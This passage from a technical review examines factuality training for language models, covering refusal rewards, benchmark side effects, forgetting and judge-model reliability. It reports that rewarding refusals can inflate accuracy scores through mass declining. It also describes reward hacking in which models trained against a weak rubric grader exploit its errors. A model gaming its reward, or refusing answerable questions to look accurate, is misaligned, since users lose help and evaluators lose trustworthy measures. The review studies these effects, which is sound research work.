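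The model that Ren and colleagues released shows how refusals can inflate a score. Their SimpleQA score is the share of attempted questions answered correctly. Amatya and colleagues tested this model and its base model on 500 questions and confirmed the reported improvement, with the score rising from 2.0% to 5.7%. But the released model declined 93.0% of the questions, compared with 10.2% for the base model, and answered only two correctly, compared with nine. It attempted only 35 questions, so one fewer correct answer would have lowered its score to 2.9%, close to the base model's 2.0%.

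The ACL 2026 version of *KnowRL* reports a milder change for the same base model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. On 300 SimpleQA questions, refusals rose from 20.3% to 40.7% and wrong answers fell from 78.0% to 57.7%. These percentages correspond to five correct answers both before and after training, so all 61 avoided errors became refusals.

Ren and colleagues also changed the reward for refusing from +1 to −1. Refusals rose at first but later fell back to 20.3%, and wrong answers returned to 78.7%. Removing the fact check had much less effect: refusals were 37.3% and wrong answers 60.7%. The drop in errors thus came mainly from rewarding refusals rather than from checking the reasoning.

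### Selective refusals with Binary RAR

Binary RAR gives refusals the full reward, so the threshold formula implies an even stronger incentive to decline than KnowRL's. Qwen3-8B still answered many questions, however. Tong Chen and colleagues attribute this to the KL penalty, because the easiest way to earn the reward under it is to keep answers that are likely to be correct and replace the others.

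In the ideal solution from the previous section, training removes wrong answers and keeps the ratio of correct answers to refusals fixed. If the base model answers a question correctly 80% of the time and declines 1% of the time, the trained model would answer it correctly 99% of the time. On a harder question, where the base model gives 2% correct answers and 2% refusals, the trained model would decline half the time. Refusals therefore increase most where the base model was usually wrong.

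The results for Qwen3-8B fit this pattern. The shares of correct answers, and of refusals before training, follow from the published figures.

| Test | Declined | Correct | Wrong | Accuracy on attempted questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | 8.4% → 55.2% | 20.4% → 18.0% | 71.2% → 26.8% | 22.3% → 40.2% |
| GPQA | 1.2% → 27.5% | 48.8% → 44.2% | 50.0% → 28.3% | 49.4% → 60.9% |

On PopQA, the model's accuracy on the questions it attempted nearly doubled. It would have stayed the same if the model had declined questions at random. The paper's abstract reports 44.4% fewer incorrect answers on PopQA and 21.7% fewer on GPQA, but these are percentage points. In relative terms, incorrect answers fell by 62% and 43%.

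### When is declining helpful?

Whether refusing more often makes a model more helpful depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer. Measured from the score for a refusal, KnowRL's penalty for a wrong answer is twice its reward for a correct one. The two are equal in TruthRL, and the penalty is only one-ninth of the reward in the method Wang and colleagues use for short questions. Wei and colleagues argue that in law or medicine, a plausible falsehood can do far more damage than a refusal. But a user who is collecting ideas, or who can quickly check a guess, may prefer a guess to a refusal.

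By this standard, Binary RAR's refusals are useful to most people. The model avoided about 18 wrong answers for every correct one it lost on PopQA, and almost five on GPQA. The released KnowRL model avoided about 58, but only because its base model was wrong on nearly every question it attempted. Declining almost every question, which is sensible on such a test, would be useless on questions the model can answer.

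In a long answer, a model can decline to give one detail and still provide the rest. The Binary RAR model sometimes does this by stating that it is uncertain about a particular fact. This is more helpful than leaving the fact out, because a reader of a short biography, for example, can't tell whether a missing date is unknown or unimportant.

Willingness to decline may also depend on the prompt. The PopQA and GPQA tests above used prompts that invited refusals. Wang and colleagues trained a model with an instruction inviting refusals in half of the prompts, but it declined none of the unanswerable questions when tested without the instruction. They recommend that developers put the instruction in the system prompt, the standing text a model receives before the user's request.

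## Instruction following, reasoning, math, code and knowledge after training

Factuality training uses fact-seeking prompts, but it changes the same parameters that a model uses to solve equations and write code. Tong Chen and colleagues ran the broadest public check for side effects, testing Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B on ten general benchmarks before and after training. All figures in the table are percentages, and those for PopQA and GPQA come from the prompt that requires a best guess.

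| Benchmark | 8B, before | 8B, VeriScore | 8B, Binary RAR | 4B, before | 4B, VeriScore | 4B, Binary RAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 54.7 | 42.2 | 53.9 | 41.7 | 38.4 | 43.0 |
| Arena-Hard | 18.7 | 14.9 | 17.9 | 12.6 | 11.7 | 12.5 |
| IFEval | 87.2 | 88.7 | 85.2 | 86.1 | 86.0 | 84.7 |
| PopQA | 20.2 | 19.6 | 20.6 | 16.4 | 15.4 | 16.4 |
| GPQA | 48.2 | 47.7 | 48.8 | 44.2 | 40.8 | 42.6 |
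| BBH | 62.4 | 61.4 | 66.4 | 60.9 | 59.1 | 58.5 |
| GSM8K | 92.8 | 92.2 | 93.4 | 91.1 | 90.8 | 90.7 |
| Minerva | 80.7 | 79.0 | 82.3 | 82.8 | 82.5 | 83.8 |
| HumanEval | 83.5 | 83.4 | 86.1 | 85.5 | 84.5 | 84.6 |
| MBPP | 67.4 | 66.9 | 67.6 | 65.7 | 66.2 | 65.0 |
| Average | 61.6 | 59.6 | 62.2 | 58.7 | 57.5 | 58.2 |

VeriScore training lowered the 8B model's average across the ten benchmarks by 2 points, but more than four-fifths of that loss came from the two chat benchmarks, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard. On the other eight, the 8B model lost 0.4 points on average with VeriScore and gained 1.0 with Binary RAR. The 4B model lost almost the same amount on these eight with either reward, 0.9 points with VeriScore and 0.8 with Binary RAR.

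### Which differences exceed chance

A benchmark score is an estimate from a limited number of questions. If a model answers a share p of n questions correctly, the standard error of its score is

√(p × (1 − p) / n)

For HumanEval, with 164 problems and a score of 83.5%, this gives 2.9 points. If two models' errors are independent, the difference between their scores must exceed about 2.8 times this figure before chance alone would produce it less than one time in 20. The true threshold is probably lower, because both models answer the same questions and much of the chance variation cancels out. How much lower depends on how many individual answers changed, which the team does not report.

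| Benchmark | Questions | Standard error of one score (points) | Change that chance would rarely produce (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 541 | 1.4 | 4.0 |
| PopQA | 500 | 1.8 | 5.0 |
| GPQA | 448 | 2.4 | 6.5 |
| BBH | 6,511 | 0.6 | 1.7 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 0.7 | 2.0 |
| Minerva | 272 | 2.4 | 6.6 |
| HumanEval | 164 | 2.9 | 8.0 |
| MBPP | 378 | 2.4 | 6.7 |

These are the standard test set sizes, except for PopQA. Every published PopQA score is a multiple of 0.2, so that evaluation probably used 500 questions.

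None of the changes in math or code exceeds even the standard error of a single score. Binary RAR's gain of 2.6 points on HumanEval, for example, is about four problems. On IFEval, the 8B model gained 1.5 points with VeriScore and lost 2.0 with Binary RAR. Both changes are slightly larger than one standard error but could easily be due to chance. The same is true of the 4B model's loss of 3.4 points on GPQA with VeriScore.

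Only BBH, the reasoning collection, shows changes that chance would rarely produce. With Binary RAR, the 8B model gained 4.0 points and the 4B model lost 2.4. The 4B model also lost 1.8 points with VeriScore. The 8B gain is weak evidence that Binary RAR improves reasoning, because the same reward lowered the score of the 4B model, which is from the same family. BBH scores can also depend on whether a program finds the final answer in the text, so a change in answer format may explain part of these differences.

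### Does the claim of no loss hold?

Tong Chen and colleagues say in their abstract that they achieved the gains in factuality without degrading instruction following, math or code. The math and code results support this, though the tests are small. The evidence is weakest for instruction following, because IFEval scores fell on both models, by 2.0 and 1.4 points. Neither drop is conclusive, but together they make a small real loss plausible.

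The 4B model's average also fell, from 58.7% to 58.2%. By the same method, the error in the difference between two ten-benchmark averages is about 0.8 points, so this result is consistent with anything from a small gain to a loss of about 2 points. It would be more accurate to claim that the tests showed no large loss.

The team's rule of stopping once any benchmark had lost more than 10% of its score also limits what the claim can mean, because the rule partly determined which results were published. Because the limit is relative, it allows larger point drops on benchmarks with higher scores. The 8B model could have fallen from 92.8% to 83.5% on GSM8K without breaking the rule, while losing about ten correct answers on PopQA would have broken it. Selection therefore can't explain why the GSM8K score moved by less than a point.

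The effect of longer training is unknown, because the team publishes no scores from runs that continued past the limit. The shortened VeriScore runs in particular may understate how much full runs would harm reasoning. The team also ran no separate general benchmarks to confirm the result. The common benchmark used by Amatya and colleagues includes TruthfulQA but not math, code or IFEval. Two of their five retrained models lost accuracy on TruthfulQA.

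### What a model knows when it must answer

After Binary RAR training, Qwen3-8B declined more than half of the PopQA questions when the prompt allowed it. When it had to answer, its accuracy was 20.6%, compared with 20.2% before training, which shows that it had not forgotten the facts. Its GPQA score rose from 48.2% to 48.8%. The 4B model's PopQA score stayed at 16.4%, and its GPQA score fell by 1.6 points, which is within error.

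Comparing the two prompts also gives a rough estimate of how many correct answers the model lost by declining. On PopQA, the trained 8B model answered 18.0% of questions correctly when it could decline and 20.6% when it could not. If its other answers stayed the same, it got only about one in 21 of the previously declined questions right (2.6 points from the 55.2% it had declined). On GPQA, the same calculation gives a success rate of 17% (4.6 points from 27.5%), below the 25% expected from random guessing among four options. With so few questions, that gap could be chance, but the model seems to have declined mainly when it could do little better than guess.

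### Checkable instructions and judged chat

AlpacaEval and IFEval both test instruction following, but their scores often moved in opposite directions. After VeriScore training, the 8B model's AlpacaEval score fell by almost a quarter, while its IFEval score rose slightly. When Tong Chen and colleagues rewarded only a judge's rating of overall quality, AlpacaEval rose by less than a point on both models, but IFEval fell by 5.0 points on the 8B model and by 11.8 on the 4B model. Both drops are larger than chance would normally produce, and the 4B model's drop, a relative loss of 14%, also breaks the team's stopping rule.

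IFEval tests whether an answer meets formal requirements, such as a ban on commas, and a vague answer can do this as well as an informative one. AlpacaEval's judge may prefer a detailed, well-organized answer even if it breaks a formal rule. This difference would explain the results, though the team did not examine which instructions the models stopped following. The scores don't always diverge, since both fell slightly when the 8B model was trained with Binary RAR. A stable IFEval score is therefore little evidence that users will find the answers helpful, and a model can keep its AlpacaEval score while getting worse at following exact instructions.

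### Why math and code barely move

Factual prompts overlap little with these subjects, and Tong Chen and colleagues point out that success in math and code depends more on structured reasoning than on recalling facts. Another possible reason is that online training with a KL penalty changes a model only slightly.

Their own results suggest that these reasons are not enough. The run that rewarded overall quality was also online and used the same algorithm and, as far as the paper describes them, the same prompts and penalty. Yet GSM8K fell by 4.7 points on the 8B model and by 4.1 on the 4B model, and chance would rarely produce a drop even half as large as either. Rewarding judged quality therefore damaged math even though the prompts were unrelated to it, while rewarding factuality did not. The effect on other skills depends on which habits the reward reinforces, as well as on the prompts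 and the algorithm.

Math scores also stayed stable without online training. After supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitated the most factual of eight answers it had generated, GSM8K scores changed by −1.2 points on the 8B model and +0.3 on the 4B model. But this training reduced the long-form hallucination rate by only 1.0 and 2.4 points, respectively, so math scores may have held steady because the training changed the models little overall.

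### Does online reinforcement learning forget less?

Better evidence on this question comes from research on catastrophic forgetting, the loss of old skills when a model learns new ones. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on math, science questions or tool use, using either GRPO or supervised fine-tuning on example answers from outside the model. They tried dozens of settings for each method and tested the resulting models on unrelated benchmarks, including HumanEval and IFEval. At equal performance on the new task, the GRPO models kept nearly all of their earlier skills, while the supervised models lost considerably more. GRPO ran without a KL penalty, so the penalty cannot explain the difference.

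Their explanation is that a task usually has many correct solutions, and online training tends to find one close to what the model already does. They demonstrate this with a small image classifier that must answer with any even digit when shown a handwritten even digit, and any odd digit when shown an odd one. In an invented example, the original network responds to an image of a 4 with "4" 50% of the time, "6" 20%, "0" 5%, and an odd digit 25%. Online training reinforces the even answers in proportion to how often the network gives them, and ideally ends at 67% for "4", 27% for "6" and 7% for "0". Supervised training on labels that happen to say "0" for every even digit ends at 100% for "0". Both solutions are perfectly accurate, but the KL divergence from the original network is about 0.3 after online training and 3.0 after supervised training.

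This divergence on the new task predicted how much a model forgot, whichever training method produced it. A simple curve relating the two accounted for 96% of the variation between runs of the classifier and 71% between language models. When Shenfeld and colleagues used supervised training with the labels that required the smallest divergence, the classifier forgot even less than it did with reinforcement learning. So reinforcement learning's advantage seems to come from the answers the model learns from, not from the algorithm itself.

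A further test on the science questions separated two features of GRPO, learning from the model's own answers and learning from wrong answers. Reinforcing only the model's own correct answers preserved old skills about as well as GRPO. An offline method that used wrong answers written by another model caused about as much forgetting as supervised training. The paper also proves that, under idealized conditions and with a reward of 0 or 1, training on the model's own answers converges to the fully successful model closest to the starting point. Binary RAR uses such a reward, unlike VeriScore, but no neural network after 2,000 steps meets the proof's conditions.

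Later work has confirmed the pattern more often than the explanation. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found that GRPO forgot less than supervised training, but the correlation between KL divergence and forgetting was only 0.52. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026), the model trained with reinforcement learning kept more of its old skill despite a larger KL divergence from the base model. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026), a study of robot-control models, found that low forgetting depended on starting from a large pretrained model and training a small set of added parameters, as well as on learning from the model's own actions.

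*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) compares the supervised and reinforcement learning objectives theoretically. With supervised training on new data alone, the optimal solution gives no weight to the old behavior, while mixing in 10% old data would preserve a weight of 10%. The reinforcement learning objective keeps the old behavior without old data. However, the analysis assumes a training target that already includes the old behavior, as a KL penalty provides, so the result supports using a KL penalty more than it supports online training itself.

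In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) make the most direct challenge, arguing that earlier studies made supervised training look worse than it is by choosing settings for the best score on the new task. On a tool-use task with Qwen2.5-7B, a lower learning rate and smaller batches lowered the new-task score by 1.0 point but preserved 9.3 points more on the old tasks. On another task from this debate, carefully tuned supervised training of Llama-3.1-8B matched GRPO's gain with essentially no forgetting. An online alternative worked across a wider range of settings, but it also caused a lot of forgetting when the settings were too aggressive.

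In factuality training, small update steps may therefore matter as much as online learning for preserving other capabilities. Tong Chen and colleagues used a learning rate of one millionth. No factuality study compares online and supervised training after tuning both to reach the same accuracy gain with the smallest loss in other capabilities, so the effects of step size and online learning remain hard to separate.

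A more specific explanation for the stable knowledge scores comes from experiments in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026). Kaplan and colleagues trained models on a mixture of facts they knew and facts they did not. In the main experiment, accuracy on other previously known facts fell by about 15 points as the model learned the new ones. Training on known facts alone caused no such fall. When Kaplan and colleagues penalized the model for moving away from its earlier output probabilities, much as a KL penalty does, accuracy fell by only about 2 points and the model still learned the new facts.

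They trace the damage to interference between similar entries. New facts about places with realistic invented names disrupted what the model knew about real places, while a million facts about random identifiers did almost no harm. A factuality reward avoids most of this problem because the model never reads the verifier's documents. It receives only a score for text it could already write, so training can change which facts it states but teaches it few new ones.

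### Checking facts inside the reasoning

KnowRL and a method called FSPO also verify the steps by which a model reaches an answer, so their effects on reasoning should be easier to see. Ren and colleagues tested KnowRL on three sets of hard questions:

| Model | GPQA Diamond | AIME 2025 | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-OR1-7B-Preview | 37.4% → 42.4% | 26.7% → 36.7% | 4.7% → 5.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 40.9% → 36.9% | 30.0% → 33.3% | 7.2% → 7.6% |

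KnowRL concludes that its method maintains reasoning ability. The results are consistent with this, but the tests are too small to prove it. AIME has 30 problems a year, so the gains amount to three more problems solved by one model and one more by the other. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, and the changes of +10 and −8 correct answers could both be due to chance. Asking the untrained models to criticize and revise their own answers matched KnowRL on AIME and beat it on GPQA. All five methods that retrained the DeepSeek model lowered its GPQA score, which may mean that retraining slightly reduces its ability or merely that its score before training was lucky.

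Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, start from the opposite problem, that training for reasoning can make models less factual. DeepSeek-R1, trained to reason with large-scale reinforcement learning, scored 7 points higher than DeepSeek-V3 on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, but 8 points lower on TruthfulQA. Xilun Chen and colleagues also found that R1's long-form hallucination rate was 10 points higher than V3's. Long reinforcement learning runs that reward only correct final answers can evidently have large side effects, though the two models also differ in other ways.

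FSPO (Factuality-aware Step-wise Policy Optimization) also scores every sentence in the reasoning against passages from Wikipedia. A small verifier gives a sentence +1 if the passages support it, −1 if they contradict it and 0 otherwise. The reward for the whole answer is the average of these scores, plus 1 if the result is correct.

FSPO then adjusts the advantage for each sentence, whereas GRPO applies one value to the whole answer. If an answer has an advantage of +0.8, FSPO keeps +0.8 for supported and neutral sentences but changes it to −0.8 for contradicted ones. If the answer has an advantage of −0.8, FSPO gives supported sentences +0.8. The model can therefore learn from a true step in a failed answer and no longer learns to repeat a false step that preceded a correct result.

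| Model | GSM8K | MATH-500 | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 65.2% → 89.5% | 35.7% → 75.5% | 38.2% → 58.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 73.2% → 89.4% | 51.6% → 74.7% | 36.7% → 54.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 77.5% → 86.2% | 33.1% → 68.3% | 26.4% → 41.1% |

These gains don't show that fact-checking improves math, because 8,000 of the 10,000 training examples were math problems, on which the model learned from correct answers alone. The evaluation also sampled words at random in proportion to their probabilities, which tends to lower the math scores of a model that hasn't had such training. Some of the improvement may therefore reflect more consistent answers.

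A fairer comparison is with ordinary GRPO on the same mixture of examples. When Li and Ng trained the Qwen base model with each method, FSPO stayed ahead during training on both MATH-500 and HaluEval-QA, a test of recognizing false answers. This suggests that checking facts did not hurt math. However, MATH-500 accuracy was similar with 1,000 to 4,000 factual questions and lower with 8,000, and they suspect that too much factual data reduces math performance. The hallucination tests use short answers, so it is uncertain whether the method would also help with long ones.

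### Abilities that remain untested

Xilun Chen and colleagues published no math or code scores for the factual reasoning recipe. This gap matters because the recipe includes a supervised stage and teaches the model a new way of reasoning, either of which could affect other skills.

Neither their paper nor the one on Binary RAR reports tests of safety behavior, creative writing or multi-turn conversations, and both used models of at most 8 billion parameters. Among the studies covered so far, only *From Refuse to Richness* reports results for creative writing, where an all-or-nothing factuality reward halved a 4B model's win rate. Baidu's KLCF experiments used a 14B model but included no general benchmarks.

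Safety tests would be easy to add. Joshi and colleagues include two in their tests of existing skills, one for resisting attempts to bypass a model's safeguards and one for refusing harmful requests. These are worth running after factuality training because it could change how often a model refuses. A bare refusal earns the full reward under Binary RAR but almost none under Meta's recipe. The training prompts are mostly harmless questions, and it is unknown whether a change in refusals would carry over to harmful requests.

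## What win rates from automatic judges show about helpfulness

No program can check whether an open-ended answer is helpful the way it can check math or code, so most of the factuality papers ask a judge model to choose the better of two answers. A stable win rate means that one judge, with one set of instructions, rates the answers about as highly as before training. This is weaker evidence of helpfulness to users than it seems, because judges often miss factual errors and sometimes choose the less accurate answer.

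### How the set-up shapes the number

The factual reasoning recipe's 54.4% win rate is against its own base model, while Binary RAR's 53.9% is against GPT-4 Turbo. Converting the win rates to odds allows a rough comparison. Before training, Qwen3-8B won 54.7% of comparisons with GPT-4 Turbo, which is odds of 54.7 / 45.3 = 1.21. After Binary RAR, its odds were 1.17. If preferences followed a single rating scale, as in chess, the trained model would beat its base model with odds of 1.17 / 1.21 = 0.97, or 49% of the time.

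| Training | Published win rate | Opponent | Win rate against own base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual reasoning recipe, Llama-3.1-8B | 54.4% | Base model | 54% (measured) |
| Precision term only, Llama-3.1-8B | 43.5% | Base model | 44% (measured) |
| Binary RAR, Qwen3-8B | 53.9% | GPT-4 Turbo | 49% (estimated) |
| VeriScore reward, Qwen3-8B | 42.2% | GPT-4 Turbo | 38% (estimated) |

The estimates are approximate, and the prompts also differ. In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) point out that a judge may prefer answer A to B, B to C, and yet C to A, which no rating scale can represent. They also varied the settings of Arena-Hard and found that the choice of opponent and the judge's instructions affected the scores most.

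The instructions also affect how well a judge notices errors. Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025), in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, had GPT-4o-mini write two long answers to each LongFact prompt in a set, then planted factual errors in one of them by hand. When they simply asked GPT-4o for the better answer, it chose the unaltered one 63% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. With Arena-Hard's longer instructions, which have the judge write its own answer first, it chose correctly 78% of the time. When it could also check claims by web search, it chose correctly 81% of the time with the simple instructions and 80% with Arena-Hard's.

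Judges also differ in the style of answer they prefer. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found that three of four judges preferred long answers, while the fourth, Skywork, did not. In a small test in *Judging the Judges* (2026), two people compared 30 pairs of answers and chose the one with markdown formatting (headings, bold text and lists) 57% of the time. Four of five judge models chose it 17 to 40 percentage points more often. If training changes only how a model formats its answers, its win rate with an automatic judge could therefore rise or fall even though most readers would hardly care.

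Length control removes one such distortion but can introduce another, because AlpacaEval's correction depends on how much shorter an answer is, regardless of what the model left out. Suppose a base model's answer contains ten true claims and five false ones. One trained model drops the five false claims, and another drops five true ones. If their answers are equally long, both get the same length correction, although the second model has removed useful information.

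A longer answer may be more complete, so adjusting for length can discount real quality along with bias. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) raise this problem in *What Wins a Vote?*, a study of about 127,000 votes on Compar:IA, a French government website where people compare chatbots. After they accounted for formatting and language, an answer one standard deviation longer had 8.3% higher odds of winning, which would raise a 50% chance to 52%. Rankings adjusted for length and style were not clearly better measures of ability than the raw ones, and Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing both. Tong Chen and colleagues report both raw and adjusted AlpacaEval figures for Binary RAR, and neither changed much. Xilun Chen and colleagues mention no length correction for their win rates.

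### When judges prefer the less accurate answer

Xilun Chen and colleagues also tested two existing models that write out long reasoning before they answer. They compared QwQ-32B with Qwen2.5-32B, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, using the same prompts and GPT-4o judge as for their own model. The team had not trained either reasoning model for factuality.

| Comparison | Prompts | Precision | Supported claims | Win rate of the reasoning model |
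|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B → QwQ-32B | All six sets | 51.4% → 38.3% | 21.9 → 27.3 | 68.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B → QwQ-32B | Factory-Hard | 22.6% → 13.9% | 8.9 → 8.8 | 75.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | All six sets | 55.0% → 44.7% | 30.7 → 27.0 | 55.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | Biography | 39.8% → 31.8% | 24.0 → 19.0 | 60.3% |

Overall, across the six sets, QwQ gave more supported facts than Qwen2.5, which might justify some of the judge's preference. But on Factory-Hard, QwQ gave no more supported facts, was less precise, and still won three-quarters of the comparisons. DeepSeek-R1 also won on biographies, though it gave a fifth fewer supported facts than V3. These reasoning models won even though their precision was 8 to 13 points lower. Their answers may have been clearer or better organized, so the wins do not necessarily mean that the judge favored the errors themselves.

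Training can strengthen such a preference. When Tong Chen and colleagues rewarded Qwen3-8B only for a judge's quality rating, it hallucinated more in long answers, but its error rate on short questions fell from 60.6% to 58.4%. The 4B model showed the same pattern. Short answers leave little room for elaboration, so the increase in long-form errors may come from the model adding details that the judge rewards. This fits the team's conclusion, from a test on a single answer, that the judge gives more weight to comprehensive coverage than to accuracy.

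Feuer and colleagues measured the same tendency on a larger scale in 2024. They took a model's answers to the Arena-Hard prompts, altered them in one way at a time and had GPT-4o-mini judge them again, with explicit instructions to consider correctness, completeness, conciseness, style and safety. Changing one important fact in every answer, for instance from "always" to "never", lowered the model's score by 13%. Compressing the answers lowered it by 63%, although the rewriting instructions required keeping every factual claim. A sarcastic tone reduced it by 96%. The judge was older and fairly weak and the prompts were mostly technical, so the exact percentages may not apply to the factuality papers.

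More recently, *Can We Trust the Judges?* (Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues, 2026) used 100 questions with known answers and five versions of each answer, from correct to badly corrupted. Six open models were given the correct answer and rated each version for factual correctness. The correlation between their ratings and the amount of corruption ranged from −0.62 to −0.74, where −1 would be perfect. Methods that split the answer into claims and checked each one reached −0.82 to −0.87. Llama-3.3-70B reached −0.74 as a judge, but −0.83 when it only split the answers into claims for a small classifier to check.

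Judging for a win rate is harder than the task in that experiment, because the judge usually has no correct answer to compare with and must weigh factual accuracy against everything else. Gharsallah and colleagues also cite an earlier benchmark of 2,400 deliberately damaged answers, on which judge models missed the damage in more than half the cases on average.

### What a falling or stable win rate can hide

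Suppose a judge cannot check facts and prefers the answer with more specific details 60% of the time. A trained model that deletes false details and changes nothing else will win 40% of comparisons with its base model. It will appear less helpful, although its users have lost only misinformation. This could explain part of the fall in win rate after precision-only training, but hardly all of it, because the win rate recovered when the reward included a relevance term.

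A stable win rate can hide a loss of helpfulness. If a trained model stops mentioning a dangerous interaction between two drugs, or omits the subject's main achievement from a biography, a judge that lacks that information won't detect the omission. Claim verifiers won't either, because they check only what the answer contains.

Gains in accuracy can also hide losses elsewhere. In the experiment by Findeis and colleagues, GPT-4o chose the answer without planted errors 63% of the time even with the simplest instructions. If factuality training removed errors of this kind and changed nothing else, the trained model should win clearly more than half of its comparisons. A win rate near 50% could mean that the judge failed to detect the improvement, or that it detected it but rated the answers worse in some other respect, and the win rate alone cannot show which.

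Researchers could separate some of these effects by deleting the unsupported claims from the base model's answers, smoothing the text and having the judge compare the edited answers with the originals. Because this test involves no training, any fall in the win rate would measure the judge's preference for unsupported detail. Neither Xilun Chen and colleagues nor Tong Chen and colleagues report such a test.

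### A weak judge in training, a stronger one in evaluation

A model trained against a judge can learn that judge's weaknesses, so a high score from the same judge is weak evidence of improvement. Xilun Chen and colleagues therefore used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for the relevance term during training and the much stronger GPT-4o for the final comparison. They argue that a gain under GPT-4o suggests the method does not depend on a particular judge.

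In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence on what can go wrong with a weak training judge. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on medical and science questions. The reward came from a grader model that checked each answer against a rubric, a list of criteria written for that question. Some runs used a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and others a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. Three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) served as a reference panel whose judgments were not used for training.

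Every 25 steps, the team calculated the share of criteria newly accepted by the training grader that all three panel members rejected.

| Training grader | Agreement with the panel (medical / science) | Newly accepted criteria that the panel rejected, medical | Same, science |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 83% / 76% | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92% / 92% | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

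With the weak grader, the training reward kept rising while the panel's score leveled off. On HealthBench, a separate medical test, the score of the model trained with the weak grader peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. Larger models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, exploited the weak grader in the same way.

In about 21% of the wrongly accepted cases, the grader gave credit for text that was on the right general topic but lacked the specific content the criterion required. If the judge used for a relevance term made the same error, it might accept general facts about immigration law as an answer about an immigration lawyer. *Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly warns that weaker judges may mislead training by accepting very long but wrong answers as correct.

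Meta's recipe gives the model less opportunity to exploit the judge. A win adds only 0.1 to the reward, the judge returns a single verdict instead of a long list of decisions, and the model trains on each prompt once, whereas Mahmoud and colleagues trained for five passes. GPT-4o's preference for the trained model is also evidence against severe exploitation, but it doesn't rule out weaknesses that both judges share. In the rubric experiments, the strong grader made far fewer mistakes than the weak one, but the types of mistakes occurred in nearly the same proportions. Xilun Chen and colleagues publish no win rates from the training judge, so readers can't check whether its score rose faster than GPT-4o's.

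A better grader does not help if its instructions leave out something important. In the medical run with the strong grader, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it judged by the rubric, but preferred the base model on 78.4% when it judged without the rubric. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness. Mahmoud and colleagues offer the content of the rubrics as a plausible explanation, though they did not test it by changing the rubrics. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewards the presence of something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% depends on whether statements are true or on what the answer should avoid.

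This result implies that checklists of facts, which some teams use to reward coverage, need a separate penalty for false claims. The panel did detect the decline in factual correctness when it judged without the rubric, so frontier models from 2026 may be better judges of accuracy than GPT-4o, at least when asked to rate it separately. Repeating the older comparisons with such judges would be inexpensive and could change some of the published win rates.

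### Whether people notice factual errors

People are an imperfect check on these judges. Findeis and colleagues had three non-experts compare the pairs of answers with planted errors. They called 18% of the pairs a tie and chose the more accurate answer in 77% of the rest, or about 63% of all pairs. GPT-4o with Arena-Hard's instructions was about as accurate as the people were on the pairs they didn't call a tie.

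Errors are also easy to miss in ordinary use. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) checked 50 chatbot responses from real conversations. Twelve contained factual claims, and nine of those had at least one error. Most of the errors were plausible, such as slightly wrong numbers or invented book titles by real authors. In two cases the user chose the response with the most mistakes. By contrast, one user, an expert on Italian comics, kept testing the model until it made something up. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025), participants read explanations of an automated agent's behavior, and where they suspected hallucinations was not significantly related to where hallucinations occurred.

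*Catch Me if You Search* (2025) found that showing participants web search results helped them detect hallucinations and lowered their ratings of the model. This suggests that people value accuracy but often lack the information to reward it. Users' ratings before and after they check the facts are therefore different measures of helpfulness, and factuality training might lower the first while raising the second.

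Votes on public comparison sites mostly capture first impressions. *DR-Arena* (2026) attributes a disagreement between human rankings and its own automated ones to what each rewarded: human voters tended to favor fluency and presentation, while the automated examiner penalized invented details. The votes are also noisy. In a check of 100 votes for *Search Arena* (2025), experts agreed with users 68% of the time when neither called a tie. None of these studies asked people to choose between a long answer with errors and a shorter one without them, a choice that factuality training often creates.

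The factuality papers do little to fill this gap. Xilun Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their study has no human validation and cite the cost of checking long answers by hand, about $4 each. At that price, checking both models' answers to all 183 biography prompts would cost about $1,500. Asking people only which answer they prefer requires no fact-checking and should cost less. Tong Chen and colleagues also measure chat quality with judge models alone. The Baidu team behind KLCF used GPT-4.1 for its win rates, and the Goodfire team used Gemini. A more informative study would ask people to choose between two answers twice, first after reading them and again after seeing which claims are false.

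## Independent reruns of the published results

Nearly all results so far come from the teams that developed the methods. In October 2026, Amatya and colleagues published the first independent reproduction of five factuality methods. A paper from May 2026 had already retrained models with two of the rewards as baselines for its own method. Both studies found much smaller gains in accuracy than the original papers, but differences in training conditions may explain part of the gap.

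### Five methods, tested twice

The reproduction study covers two offline methods from 2024, FLAME and FactAlign, and three online ones: KnowRL, Meta's factual reasoning recipe (called FactGRPO in the study) and FAITH. FAITH estimates whether the model knows an answer and adds this estimate to the prompt. The five original papers have no base model or test set in common, so readers cannot compare the published gains directly.

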